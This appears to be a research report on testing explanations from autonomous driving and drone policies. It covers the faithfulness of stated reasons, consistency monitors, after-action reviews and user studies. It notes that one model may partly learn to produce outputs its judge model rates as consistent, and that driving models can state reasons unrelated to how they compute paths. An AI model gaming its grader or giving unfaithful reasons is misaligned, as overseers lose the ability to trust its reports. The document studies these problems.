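On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, 61.4% of Pinocchio's outputs were consistent throughout, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths and 57.5% for one rewarded for giving reasons similar to an expert's, as in Nvidia's method. Pinocchio's average path error was about 4% higher than that of the model rewarded only for accurate paths. Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the results, so some of the gain may come from Pinocchio learning to produce outputs that Gemini rates as consistent.

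In the test with added hazards, the new model's reason and path responded together in 7.6% of scenes, 1.6 times Alpamayo 1.5's rate but a difference of only about two scenes in 66. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the reason. Their training removes some unfaithful reasons but doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are faithful.

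### Checking agreement while the car drives

Checking whether a driving model's path matches its stated reason may give a useful warning, even if the check can't identify causes. Yu and colleagues examined 100 sound reasons. Of the 26 paths that didn't match their reason, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 paths that matched.

Of the automatic monitors tested on these cases, the best was a language model given the car's position relative to its lane. It caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and raised 4 false alarms. A monitor with fixed rules, modelled on Nvidia's agreement reward, caught only 9 and raised 13 false alarms. If Nvidia's original check has similar gaps, the company's 37% improvement in agreement is hard to interpret.

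Speed is a problem for live use because the driving model produces a new plan every tenth of a second. One language model took almost four seconds per check. The fastest AI judge needed about a tenth of a second but raised 22 false alarms. In another test, waiting for two alarms in a row reduced false alarms, but the share of mismatches caught fell from 88% to 60%. A tester who runs the monitor on recordings after a drive can use the slower, more accurate version.

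A monitor can also compare the plan with its predicted outcome. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on simulated robot arms in *Do What You Say*. The robot writes a plan, such as picking up the soup, and generates several possible sequences of movements. A simulator predicts the result of each, and a vision-language model selects the one that best fits the plan. This raised task success by 8% on familiar tasks and by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of tasks. The method assumes that the plan is right, so if a car wrongly plans to overtake, selecting the path that best matches the plan makes the car more likely to carry out the mistake.

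*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) adjusts how strongly a driving model's stated reason influences its planned path. Alpamayo 1.5 passed 262 of 300 simulated scenes with this adjustment and 252 without it. A tester would need the setting logged, because the same sentence could determine one plan and barely affect another.

### A procedure for testers

A test operator who receives such a model can do the second and third steps below with recordings and a map. The other steps require access to the model, so engineers have to do them. They can edit reasons and remove objects using recorded drives, but for the last step they need a simulator to see whether the car stops.

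1. **Record the version and its outputs.** Save the images, reason, path and random seed for each plan. Results for Alpamayo 1.5 may not apply to Alpamayo 2 Super, which Nvidia released in August 2026.
2. **Compare the reason with the scene before looking at the path.** Count the results separately for each manoeuvre, and include the manoeuvres that matter most for the planned use.
3. **Compare the path with the reason.** Measure sideways movement relative to the lane, and allow for stops that take longer than the path covers.
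4. **Edit the reason.** Put the original back first, to confirm that the path stays the same. Then try a paraphrase and an opposite decision, each with several random seeds.
5. **Remove the named object.** Also remove an object of similar size that the reason doesn't mention. If the reason is faithful, the first change should usually affect the path more than the second.
6. **Insert a false reason.** Put pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles in the road, insert text that the road is clear, and record when the car fails to stop.

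Stated reasons may pass the check for some manoeuvres and fail it for others. If a car's reasons pass for following traffic but fail for yielding, the operator can use the reasons for following traffic to predict its behaviour and should treat the reasons for yielding as suggestions for further tests. For example, if the stated reason for slowing is a cyclist, but the car slows just as much when engineers remove the cyclist, the operator still doesn't know whether it slows for cyclists. The next test should put a cyclist on an otherwise empty road.

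## Reviewing a test mission with operators

Operators with good explanations still need a way to work through them. Without one, two operators who watch the same flight can disagree about the drone just because they opened different charts. Researchers at Oregon State University therefore developed After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI), a procedure that helps people such as test operators decide when to rely on an AI agent. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) presented the first version.

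### What the method takes from the Army

The US Army devised the after-action review in the mid-1970s to give soldiers feedback after training. As Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) describe it in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, a leader collects data during the exercise and opens the session with the rules and the training objectives. The group then discusses what the commander intended, what happened, why it happened and how to improve. The leader asks open questions to bring out different views, and the session ends with a plan for future training. Dodge and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies that found such reviews had a moderate practical benefit, but those studies concerned people's performance, not AI.

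AAR/AI keeps the order of the questions in the Army's review. The main change is that the agent under review can't take part in the discussion as a soldier would, so the reasons for its actions have to come from an explanation. The Army's review is also a team discussion meant to improve the team, while in AAR/AI a facilitator asks the questions and each person assesses the agent individually.

### Failures and faults

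*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) adapts two terms from software engineering. A failure is a visible decision that falls short of the user's standards. A fault is the erroneous reasoning behind it, which an explanation may reveal. The paper compares a failure to a symptom and a fault to the disease that causes it.

A fault doesn't always produce a failure. If the drone underestimates the wind on the ridge but the wind happens to drop, it arrives on time and the flight record looks fine. The same fault could cause a crash in winter, so a test operator has to look for faults in successful flights too.

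### Seven steps, applied to one decision

The agent in the Oregon State studies looks ahead, predicting the situations its actions would lead to. Suppose engineers build a version of the supply drone that does the same. At the fork, it predicts the battery charge halfway along each route and at the field post, then estimates the chance of delivery. One morning, with a light load and little wind, it takes the valley. The review might go as follows:

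1. **Define the rules.** The facilitator explains how the session works, what the screens show and which actions the drone can take.
2. **Explain the objective.** The facilitator explains what the drone's training rewarded, including how it weighs delay against damage.
3. **Say what should happen.** The recording stops just before the fork, and the operator writes: "Ridge, because the wind is light."
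4. **Say what happened.** The operator watches the next part and writes: "It took the valley and arrived late."
5. **Say why.** The operator guesses at a reason, perhaps a faulty wind reading, and only then opens the explanation. The operator marks anything that looks wrong and describes it.
6. **Draw a lesson from the decision.** The operator writes down what the drone should do differently, and whether to let it make this kind of decision alone.
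7. **Draw lessons from the session.** After repeating steps 3 to 6 for other decisions, the operator looks for patterns.

In step 5, the explanation might contain these predictions:

| Route | Charge at the fork | Charge halfway | Charge at the field post | Chance of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 80% | 57% | 36% | 74% |
| Valley | 80% | 46% | 52% | 92% |

The operator can find the fault without knowing anything about neural networks. A battery can't gain charge in flight, yet the predicted charge for the valley rises from 46% to 52%. According to the log, the drone landed with 21%. The late delivery is the failure, and the faulty battery prediction may explain it. To check, engineers can correct the prediction, replay the decision and see whether the drone takes the ridge.

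If the operator finds the same error on other valley flights, the problem is more serious than a late delivery. A heavier load and a cold battery would leave less than 21% charge, and the drone might set off through the valley without enough to get out.

At step 3, Dodge and colleagues asked what *should* happen next, while Khanna and colleagues asked what the agent *would* do. An operator who wrongly predicts what the drone would do doesn't understand it yet, while one who predicts the detour correctly but thinks it's a bad idea has found a failure. A test operator should therefore answer both questions before watching.

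### The game and its agent

Oregon State's studies used Tug of War, a custom game built with the strategy game StarCraft II. Two AI players each defend two bases, one in each lane. At up to 40 decision points, each player chooses which buildings to buy, and the buildings produce troops that fight without further instructions. A player wins by destroying one of the opponent's bases. If all four bases survive, the player with the weakest base loses. Each AI player therefore makes choices similar to mission decisions and does no motor control.

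Khanna and colleagues describe how the agent chooses an action. A learned function ranks the actions the agent can afford and keeps the top 20, then ranks the opponent's possible replies and keeps the top 10. A second function predicts the state that would follow each combination. The agent repeats these steps once from the predicted states, considering fewer actions. A third function estimates the chance of winning from each final state, and the agent picks the action that gives it the best chance if the opponent makes its best replies.

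The explanation shows part of this search as a tree of actions and predicted states. It also splits each chance of winning by which base would decide the game, much as reward bars split an action value. A player who knows the rules can check the predicted states the way the drone's operator checked the battery.

### A controlled experiment

Khanna and colleagues tested whether the procedure helps people find faults, randomly assigning 33 participants to AAR/AI and 32 to a comparison group. All 65 had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games, and none had ever taken a class in AI or machine learning.

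After a 30- to 40-minute tutorial, participants watched a replay of a game that they knew the agent would lose. The replay paused at two decision points, which the researchers had chosen because they contained faults. At each one, participants predicted the agent's next move, watched it and searched the explanation for problems. They had between 10 and 40 minutes per decision point. Both groups saw the same explanation, which covered five of the 20 actions the agent had considered.

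The comparison group answered one question about what the agent had just done, then moved freely around the explanation, marking and describing problems. The AAR/AI group also wrote why they thought the agent had made its move and what they would change, and answered similar questions about each problem. They could label each problem and had to finish one row of the explanation before starting another.

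The explanation contained ten known faults, five at each decision point. In one, the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another, it predicted opposite results for two almost identical purchases.

Participants could earn two points per fault, one for marking the right place and one for describing the fault correctly. Recall is the number of points earned divided by the 20 available. Precision is the number of points divided by twice the number of reports. Someone who earned 5 points with 12 reports would have a recall of 5/20 = 0.25 and a precision of 5/24 = 0.21. These were the averages:

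| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Precision | 0.179 | 0.116 |

All three differences were statistically significant, though the one for precision only narrowly (p = 0.046). The gain in precision matters because people can raise their recall by reporting everything. More people found each of the ten faults with AAR/AI than without it. Khanna and colleagues write that AAR/AI participants were "almost six times as likely" to find any particular fault, but this figure is an odds ratio, and their average recall was about three times that of participants without AAR/AI.

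### How far to trust the result

The procedure helped, but the AAR/AI group still earned less than a quarter of the available points. A person who marked the right place but described the fault wrongly got half the points, so the group may have noticed more than a quarter of the faults, but they missed or misdescribed most of them. Most of their reports also earned no credit, partly because repeated reports of one fault counted only once. An operator who finds no faults in such a review has weak evidence that the agent has none.

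The faults were also easier to see than normal. All ten occurred naturally, but people in pilot tests rarely found the subtle ones, so the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten. For the base that regained health, they changed the predictions so that its health rose from 20 to 100. They left only one fault unaltered, a prediction with one soldier too few. At least one person using AAR/AI found it, but nobody in the comparison group did. This suggests that the procedure can help with subtle faults, but a single fault is weak evidence.

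The AAR/AI group got the extra questions, the labels and the fixed order together, so it is unclear which part of the procedure caused the difference. Both groups made predictions, so prediction can't explain it. Labels may have helped, since people who used labels about AI concepts, counting or the game tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.54. But people who understood the faults better may have written better labels.

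The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on the task, which may explain some of the gain. A third group, required to spend the same time without the procedure, would have helped to separate the effect of the procedure from that of the extra time. The groups didn't differ significantly in reported workload, although Khanna and colleagues had expected AAR/AI to be more tiring, because the most effective explanations in their earlier study of reward bars and saliency maps had demanded more mental effort.

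Real test missions are harder to review in other ways. The researchers picked decisions that contained faults and cut the explanation down to a part that included all the faults, whereas a test operator has to find such decisions first. A game also has exact rules, so an impossible prediction is easy to prove wrong. The drone's battery prediction was similarly clear, but an operator who thinks a predicted gust looks too weak has no rule to check it against. The researchers also asked participants what they would change, but not whether they would let the agent decide for them, which a test operator has to answer.

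One way to find more faults is to bring back the Army's team. If each operator has an independent 25% chance of finding a given fault, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four operators reviewing the same flight separately will find it (1 − 0.75⁴). The real figure would be lower, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. If each operator wrote 13 reports, engineers would also have to check about 50, and most of those would probably not reveal a fault.

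### Choosing the explanation to review

Two earlier studies reported by Dodge and colleagues are relevant to which explanation the operator should open in step 5. They show how people use AAR/AI, but they had no comparison group without it, so they can't show that it works.

In the first study, 11 students who knew strategy games thought aloud while reviewing eight decisions on paper diagrams. The review took about 50 minutes, with a briefing before and a questionnaire afterwards. Many commented that the procedure kept their thinking organised or logical, though some found the questions repetitive. Several read too much into the diagrams. One participant seemed certain that the agent had a long-term plan to destroy a particular base, when it looked only two steps ahead. The drone's operator could make the same mistake by concluding from one tree that the drone prefers sheltered routes.

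The second study gave 22 students either the tree of predicted states or an explanation of the same agent that showed only the possible actions and their scores, as a policy without a predictive model would. The researchers counted 48 comments that drew on the explanation from students with the tree and 20 from those with only scores. The types of fault they reported matter more than these totals. Students with only scores could only disagree with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it hadn't spent its money. Some students with the tree found specific predictions that had turned out wrong.

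If a drone's policy supplied only action values, its operator would be in the same position as the students who were given scores. Engineers could add predictions from a simulator, but any errors in those predictions wouldn't be errors in the policy.

The default display also matters. Of the 21 students with usable screen recordings, 10 never opened any hidden part of the explanation. Others wanted to see actions that the agent had given low ratings. If the supply drone's display initially shows only the best-rated route, many operators may never look at the ridge.

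### Choosing the decisions to review

Reviewing every decision takes a long time. A flight with ten mission decisions takes an hour to review at six minutes per decision, roughly the pace of the first study, and almost seven hours at the 40 minutes per decision that Khanna and colleagues allowed.

*Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, presents a visual tool that helps users choose which decisions to examine. It covers one long game rather than many games and applies the review questions at three levels. Users start with charts of the whole game and pick decisions that look important. They then predict and watch each of those decisions, and finally open the search tree.

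The paper demonstrates the tool with an invented user, Jane, who wants to know why the agent lost. One chart shows her that one of the agent's bases began to lose health at decision 13, and a second chart shows that the enemy had started building up forces in that lane at decision 11. The agent had expected the enemy to buy one expensive unit there, but the enemy bought nine cheap ones. Jane predicts that the agent will defend the lane, but it spends its money in the other one. In the tree, almost all the agent's options have a 98% to 99% chance of winning, so she concludes that it underestimated the threat. She later finds two purchases that differ by one soldier, one with a 98.7% chance of winning and the other with 0.5%.

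Tabatabai and colleagues didn't test the tool with users. According to XAITK's web page *After Action Review for AI (AARfAI)*, the tool works only with the custom game, although its developers believe the benefits would carry over to other fields.

Jane could also work back from a defeat. A successful delivery gives reviewers no such starting point, but engineers can have software compare the drone's predictions with the log after every flight. If the drone landed with 21% of its charge when the prediction was 52%, the flight deserves a review even if the medicine arrived on time.

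### Reviews outside the game

Researchers still cite AAR/AI, for instance in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), but a brief search found no published use of it with real vehicles or professional testers. The closest later work is about people who work alongside machines.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 66 people supervised two simulated ground vehicles, reviewed the mission and then supervised a second mission. The reviews used a replay with the vehicles' status and hazards highlighted, an ordinary screen recording, or only a spoken account. Performance improved overall, with no significant difference between the three formats. Everyone had a review, so the improvement may be due to practice rather than the reviews.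 The reviews were also meant to train the supervisors, not to assess the vehicles.

*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) presents a review tool for people who play the building game Minecraft with an AI partner. The tool, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, replays both players' views side by side, marks the AI's decisions on a timeline and includes a chatbot that answers questions. The chatbot works from a log and a description of the agent, not from the video, so it has no information about anything those two sources omit. The paper also cites earlier work in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate, so a test operator would need to check the chatbot's answers against the log.

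Gu and colleagues propose a user study that would introduce random errors into the AI's perception, decisions or actions and test whether people notice. They don't report any results. Before relying on its own reviews, a test team could similarly plant known errors in a few recorded flights and count how many its operators find.

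## Measuring whether explanations improve operators' judgement

After the test week, the supply drone's operator has to tell the unit whether to fly it over the new pass in winter. The operator could approve a drone that will crash or reject one that would deliver safely. Explanations improve the operator's judgement if they make these errors rarer, but researchers have seldom tested whether they do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. Most user studies also set simpler tasks than the operator's.

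### Tasks with right answers

Researchers can test an explanation by what people can do with it. Four tasks are common:

| Task | Question about the supply drone | What a right answer doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Will it take the ridge or the valley? | Whether the operator knows the reason |
| Identify the goal | Did its training favour speed or avoiding damage? | Whether it achieves that goal |
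| Choose the better system | Which of two drones should carry this load? | Whether either drone is good enough |
| Know when to intervene | Should it turn back now? | Whether the operator would foresee the problem before take-off |

These answers need a baseline. If the drone takes the ridge on 80% of mornings, an operator who always answers "ridge" is right 80% of the time without understanding the drone's policy. A useful test therefore includes many unusual mornings and a group that sees no explanation.

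Questionnaires about trust, satisfaction and understanding are easier to run but have no right answers. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) warns that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex causal systems. Operators who did so would make an explanation look more effective on a questionnaire than it was.

### Choosing between two supply drones

In a study of COGLE, the research system with simulated supply drones, participants picked the better of two imperfect drones for each mission. The explanations compared what the two drones would do and gave reasons based on each drone's strengths and weaknesses, which the developers had found by experiment. Maps also highlighted obstacles that participants might overlook.

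Participants saw the explanations after choosing, so the study measured whether they learned to choose better on their own. According to *Explaining autonomous drones*, the effect was small. Participants didn't learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

The developers concluded that explanations would help more if shown before the decision. The risks combine differently on each mission, so a lesson from one may not apply to the next. An explanation shown beforehand only has to point out the risks of the two plans under consideration. They proposed this version as decision support, to help users judge when to trust the system, but they report no test of it in their preprint's abstract.

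Showing explanations earlier would not help a test operator judge winter missions that nobody has planned yet. A choice between two drones is also too narrow, because the right answer may be to send neither.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, asked 124 people at Oregon State University to predict an AI agent's actions in a custom game. None had taken an AI course or was majoring in computer science. At each of 14 decision points, a tank controlled by the agent attacked one of four objects. Participants predicted each attack, then watched it and saw a saliency map, reward bars, both or neither, depending on their group. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

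People who saw both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. Reward bars also exposed an error in the agent's estimates. These estimates included heavy losses from damaging friendly forces, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy, because they still reflected random attacks from training. Only eight participants noticed this, and all eight had seen reward bars.

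The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved over time. For four decisions, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted correctly, which left little room for explanations to help. For two other decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing.

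Sometimes the extra information seemed to do harm. At three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Someone without explanations could correctly predict an attack on the weakest enemy, while someone with both might try to account for every map and bar.

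An operator could likewise describe a drone well in general terms and still mispredict its next decision. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, a later summary of this work by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how the mixed results led the Oregon State team to develop other explanations and then the after-action review procedure, which helped people find more faults.

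*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) did find learning in a study of saliency maps for the game Pac-Man. Accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the trials to 65.5% in the second.

### Identifying the goal

Towers and colleagues trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. They showed 100 online participants explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

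| Explanation | Correct answers | Correct when confident or very confident | Average rating for understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

Participants rated the video and the description of the next action almost equally for understanding, but their accuracy with the two explanations differed by 24 percentage points. With the description, they were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers, but those answers were hardly better than guesses. The reward chart received the lowest ratings but led to the second-highest accuracy. A team that used questionnaires to choose its explanations could therefore pick the wrong ones.

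Even the 34.9% accuracy with the reward chart overstates how well the chart worked. Only the agent that tried to lose a life expected negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus signs, and they did so 50.5% of the time. For the other three goals, their accuracy averaged about 30%. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

The best explanation was a recording of behaviour. Test operators already watch recordings, so a new kind of explanation has to add something that recordings lack. The survey was short, with a median completion time of 14 minutes, and some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. Operators with more training might do better with the reward chart.

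### Format, computing experience and a crash

The same information can help some people more than others. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) explained a simulated car's policy to each of 231 online participants using a decision tree, a paragraph of text, simplified text or program code. Participants watched four short clips of the car on a motorway and predicted what it would do next, first without the explanation and then with it.

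People with the tree gave about one more correct answer out of four than people with either kind of text, but participants rated the simplified text more useful than the tree. The tree's advantage over simplified text was smaller for people with little computing experience, and only 46 of the 231 participants reported having any. A test team should therefore try the formats on its own operators, who may never have read a decision tree.

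In half the conditions, participants watched a video of the car reaching a finish line before they made their predictions. In the other half, they watched it crash. The car used the same policy in both videos. People who saw the crash had a less favourable attitude to the system, but they predicted its behaviour just as well. An operator's opinion of a drone may similarly depend on how the first flight went. Tambwekar and Gombolay cite another study in which people who first saw an agent fail made less accurate decisions, so seeing an early failure may sometimes affect decisions as well as attitudes.

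The policy in this study was a decision tree that a person had specified, so all four explanations were exact, which may not be true of explanations based on a surrogate tree.

### Why higher trust is not better judgement

Suppose an operator judges ten policies, five sound and five flawed. Without explanations, the operator accepts three sound policies and two flawed ones, so six of the ten decisions are right. With explanations, the operator accepts all five sound policies and four flawed ones. Trust has risen, from five acceptances to nine, but the number of right decisions is still six and the number of flawed policies accepted has doubled.

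An early study by Charles River Analytics, a US research company that took part in DARPA's programme, reported that an explanation display increased trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) tested the display with 18 people who watched agents play the maze game Amidar. The display showed how well the agent estimated its future score, how closely the situation resembled its training, and how it would do if the game changed slightly.

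Average trust was 3.32 out of 5 with the display and 2.60 without it. This difference is statistically significant according to the abstract, but not according to the results section (p = 0.058). User acceptance was significantly higher with the display, at 4.02 compared with 2.67, but the acceptance questions were about whether the display was useful and easy to use, not whether the agent was fit for a task. Predictions of the agents' performance were only slightly better with the display.

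Higher trust might have been a mistake, because the agent that prompted this work played much worse when the researchers removed a single enemy from the game. A good explanation could therefore have lowered people's trust in it. The trust questionnaire can't separate these outcomes because it gives points both for "I am able to judge when I should trust and not trust" the player and for feeling that the player performs well. Someone who correctly concludes that the agent is unreliable loses points on the second statement.

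*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models* describes the company's later study, which used a better measure. Participants played a small StarCraft II battle and could hand some of their troops to an AI helper. The researchers had made the helpers fail in about a third of the rounds, under fixed conditions such as an enemy in the bottom-left quarter while the player had an odd number of soldiers. After receiving explanations, participants scored higher and made better choices about when to use the helper. Some lured enemies out of the bottom-left quarter to prevent the failure.

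Explanations did not convince every participant. Some dismissed a helper as "terrible" after a few failures, and others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human would fail that way. Experienced pilots or ship's officers might react similarly to a policy's strange mistakes. Guided practice and contrasting examples of good and bad behaviour helped participants correct these beliefs.

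*Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) also reports that plain-language explanations improved the joint performance of people and agents by 25.1% in a driving task and 16.9% in a StarCraft II task. These scores measure how well people worked with the agents, but not whether they would have rejected an unsuitable one.

### Intervening in a drone swarm

Operators have less time to read explanations when they supervise a system live. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) showed people recordings of search missions with several drones. The display explained events such as a drone flying lower because of mist. Each of 78 novices watched one of five 90-second videos, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

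When two drones reported events at once, 64% of novices understood both events with a minimal explanation and 48% with a detailed one. The groups averaged about 16 people, so this gap is only two or three people, but other results also suggest that novices were overloaded. When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of novices checked its video or wanted to. In the videos where two drones reported events and one was wrong, only about 20% checked both video feeds.

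In one video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted the mistake. In another, a drone with a mechanical fault requested manual control, and six of the seven noticed and said they would take over. An operator may therefore respond well when a drone requests manual control but still miss a mistake that the drone does not flag, so a test of intervention has to include both situations.

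Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' errors. Their experiment can't establish this because every video included explanations. People might have accepted the false detection just as often without an explanation.

The study also relied on what people reported and what they said they would do. *Human Perceptions of Reliability of Autonomous Drone Systems Under Dynamic Disturbances* describes a more direct measure, in which participants watched an autonomous system under controlled disturbances and could trigger an emergency landing. The strength of the disturbance significantly affected their decisions to intervene.

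### Explaining a team of agents

A group of drones can be harder to judge than a single one because each may act on different information. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, summarise such a team as a diagram of tasks, with arrows between tasks that must happen in a certain order. Software also answers questions about the team. For example, it might state that robots 2 and 4 can do task C only after task A, and that task B "may" have to come first. Here "may" means that the recordings don't show whether B must come first.

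Twenty people recruited through university mailing lists answered questions about simulated robot teams. On average, they got 4.25 out of 6 right with the new summaries and 3.1 with separate graphs for each robot. Although they learned their scores before rating the two formats on seven qualities, their ratings differed significantly only on completeness. In a second study, 21 people got significantly more questions right with answers from the new method than with answers from an adapted older method, and they rated the new method's answers higher on all seven qualities.

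Both studies compared new explanations with other explanations, so they show that the new ones were better, but not how well people would have done with recordings alone. The comparison of causal graphs with SHAP values had the same limitation. Many of the questions about summaries, such as whether one task must come before another, also tested whether people could read the diagram. An operator needs to know whether the team is fit for a mission, which the diagram doesn't state.

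### Why the results disagree

Some of the studies let people consult the explanation while they answered, as in an open-book exam. Others tested what people remembered and could apply to a new case:

| Study | Explanation available while answering? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | No, for predictions | No explanation |
| Towers and colleagues | Yes | Guessing and other explanations |
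| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Yes, for the second set of predictions | The same people's earlier predictions and other formats |
| Boggess and colleagues | Yes | Another explanation |

COGLE's study also tested what people had learned from earlier explanations, and its results were weak, like those of the Oregon State predictions. The clearest gains came from open-book tests, except in the later StarCraft II study, where participants had to apply what they had learned to new rounds. But the helpers in that study failed according to simple, fixed rules, and an experimenter guided participants through the explanations. A drone's failures would be harder to learn if they depended on wind, load, battery and terrain together.

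A test operator needs both abilities, because the explanation is on the screen during a review, but the operator's verdict must also be valid for later missions.

The participants also differed from test operators. Most were students, online workers or gamers, and the closest to operators were seven people with drone experience, whom the researchers found through personal contacts. Operators know more about weather and terrain than these participants did, which should help them notice an implausible reason. They may also have firmer expectations of how a vehicle ought to behave. Results from students can't show which of these differences matters more.

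### A test that an evaluation team could run

The following design measures the supply drone operator's actual decision. It needs 40 operators and eight versions of the drone's policy, four sound and four flawed. At 40 minutes per policy, each operator would need a little over five hours.

1. Set the unit's limit in advance, such as one lost drone in 100 flights. Simulate enough winter missions with each policy to establish whether it meets the limit, and leave out borderline cases.
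2. Build in different flaws. One policy might ignore the battery charge, and another might have trained only with light loads. The flawed policies should fly as well as the sound ones in the recordings that operators see, and operators shouldn't know how many are flawed.
3. Assign 20 operators at random to a group with explanations and 20 to a group without. Give both groups the same recordings, logs, maps and time, and equally long training.
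4. Ask operators to predict decisions on missions they haven't seen, with colder weather, heavier loads and a different pass. Let the explanation group consult its earlier explanations for half of these missions only, to separate learning from looking things up.
5. Have each operator accept or reject each policy for the winter missions and state a confidence from 50% to 100%. Decisions made with 90% confidence should be right about nine times in ten.
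6. Run some simulated flights live. Include faults that the drone reports and faults that it doesn't, and count missed, late and needless interventions.
7. Collect ratings of trust and satisfaction last. They can show whether operators would want to use the explanations, but they don't count towards the score for judgement.

A small pilot should come first. If operators without explanations already reject every flawed policy, the flaws are too obvious for the test to show any benefit.

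If more operators are available, a third group could receive explanations of a different policy. If this group judges as well as the group with the correct explanations, the benefit probably came from closer attention rather than the explanations' content.

Each main group makes 80 decisions about flawed policies and 80 about sound ones. The results might look like this:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
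|---|---|---|
| Flawed policies wrongly accepted | 32 of 80 (40%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Sound policies wrongly rejected | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28 of 80 (35%) |
| All decisions correct | 112 of 160 (70%) | 116 of 160 (72.5%) |

The overall score barely changes, but the explanations halve wrong acceptances, the more dangerous error, and make operators reject more good drones. If all decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point drop in wrong acceptances would run from about 6 to 34 points. The real interval is probably wider, because each operator makes several decisions and someone who misses one flaw may tend to miss others.

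Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is and how common flawed policies are outside the test. Suppose accepting a flawed policy counts as 10 points of harm and rejecting a sound one counts as 1. If 5 of every 100 policies are flawed, operators without explanations would accept 2 flawed policies and reject 19 sound ones, for a total of 39 points. With explanations, they would accept 1 and reject about 33, for a total of about 43, so the explanations would do slightly more harm than good. Under these assumptions, explanations reduce the total harm only if more than about 7% of policies are flawed. The team could not have worked out this threshold from the overall scores of 70% and 72.5%.

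## Deciding where the system may be used

The supply drone's operator can accept the drone for winter, restrict it, retest it or reject it, although the unit wants a yes or no. The decision can differ between kinds of mission. Together, these decisions define the drone's operating envelope, the set of conditions and missions in which the unit may use it. Explanations help the operator define the envelope mainly by suggesting what to test.

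### From a suspected reason to a test

Suppose the explanations suggest that the drone avoids valleys because of wind, but every valley it avoided in the test week was both windy and narrow, and narrow valleys interrupt radio contact. The new pass leads through a wide valley. The drone will avoid that valley on windy days if wind is the reason, but will fly through in any wind if narrowness is the reason.

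To find out, the operator needs trials in all four combinations of wind and width. Each trial takes only a few minutes, because the drone just has to reach the fork and choose a route. The operator should write down a prediction first, since almost any result can look like confirmation afterwards. Ten trials of each combination might give these results:

| | Took the valley in calm air | Took the valley in strong wind |
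|---|---|---|
| Wide valley | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Narrow valley | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The drone took the valley in 17 of 20 calm trials but only 3 of 20 windy ones, while width made little difference. The windy days may also have been colder, so engineers should repeat the comparison in the simulator and change only the wind reading.

Further trials at different wind speeds might show that the drone starts to avoid valleys when the wind reaches 8 metres a second. That alone isn't a reason to limit its use, because the detour may do no harm if the ridge is open. But if a storm makes both routes windy, the drone may turn back without delivering the medicine. The operator could therefore write: "Do not rely on this drone for urgent deliveries when the wind in the valley exceeds 7 metres a second."

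The full envelope might look like this:

| Missions | Verdict | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Known routes, up to 2 kg, above freezing, gusts up to 7 m/s | Accept | 60 missions without a failure |
| The new pass in the same conditions | Restrict: a person follows each flight and can order the drone back | Trials at the fork, but few complete flights |
| Below freezing, or more than 2 kg | Retest | No flights |
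| Take-off with less than 70% charge | Reject until engineers retrain the policy | In simulation, the drone crossed the ridge on a low battery |

### What 60 missions without a failure show

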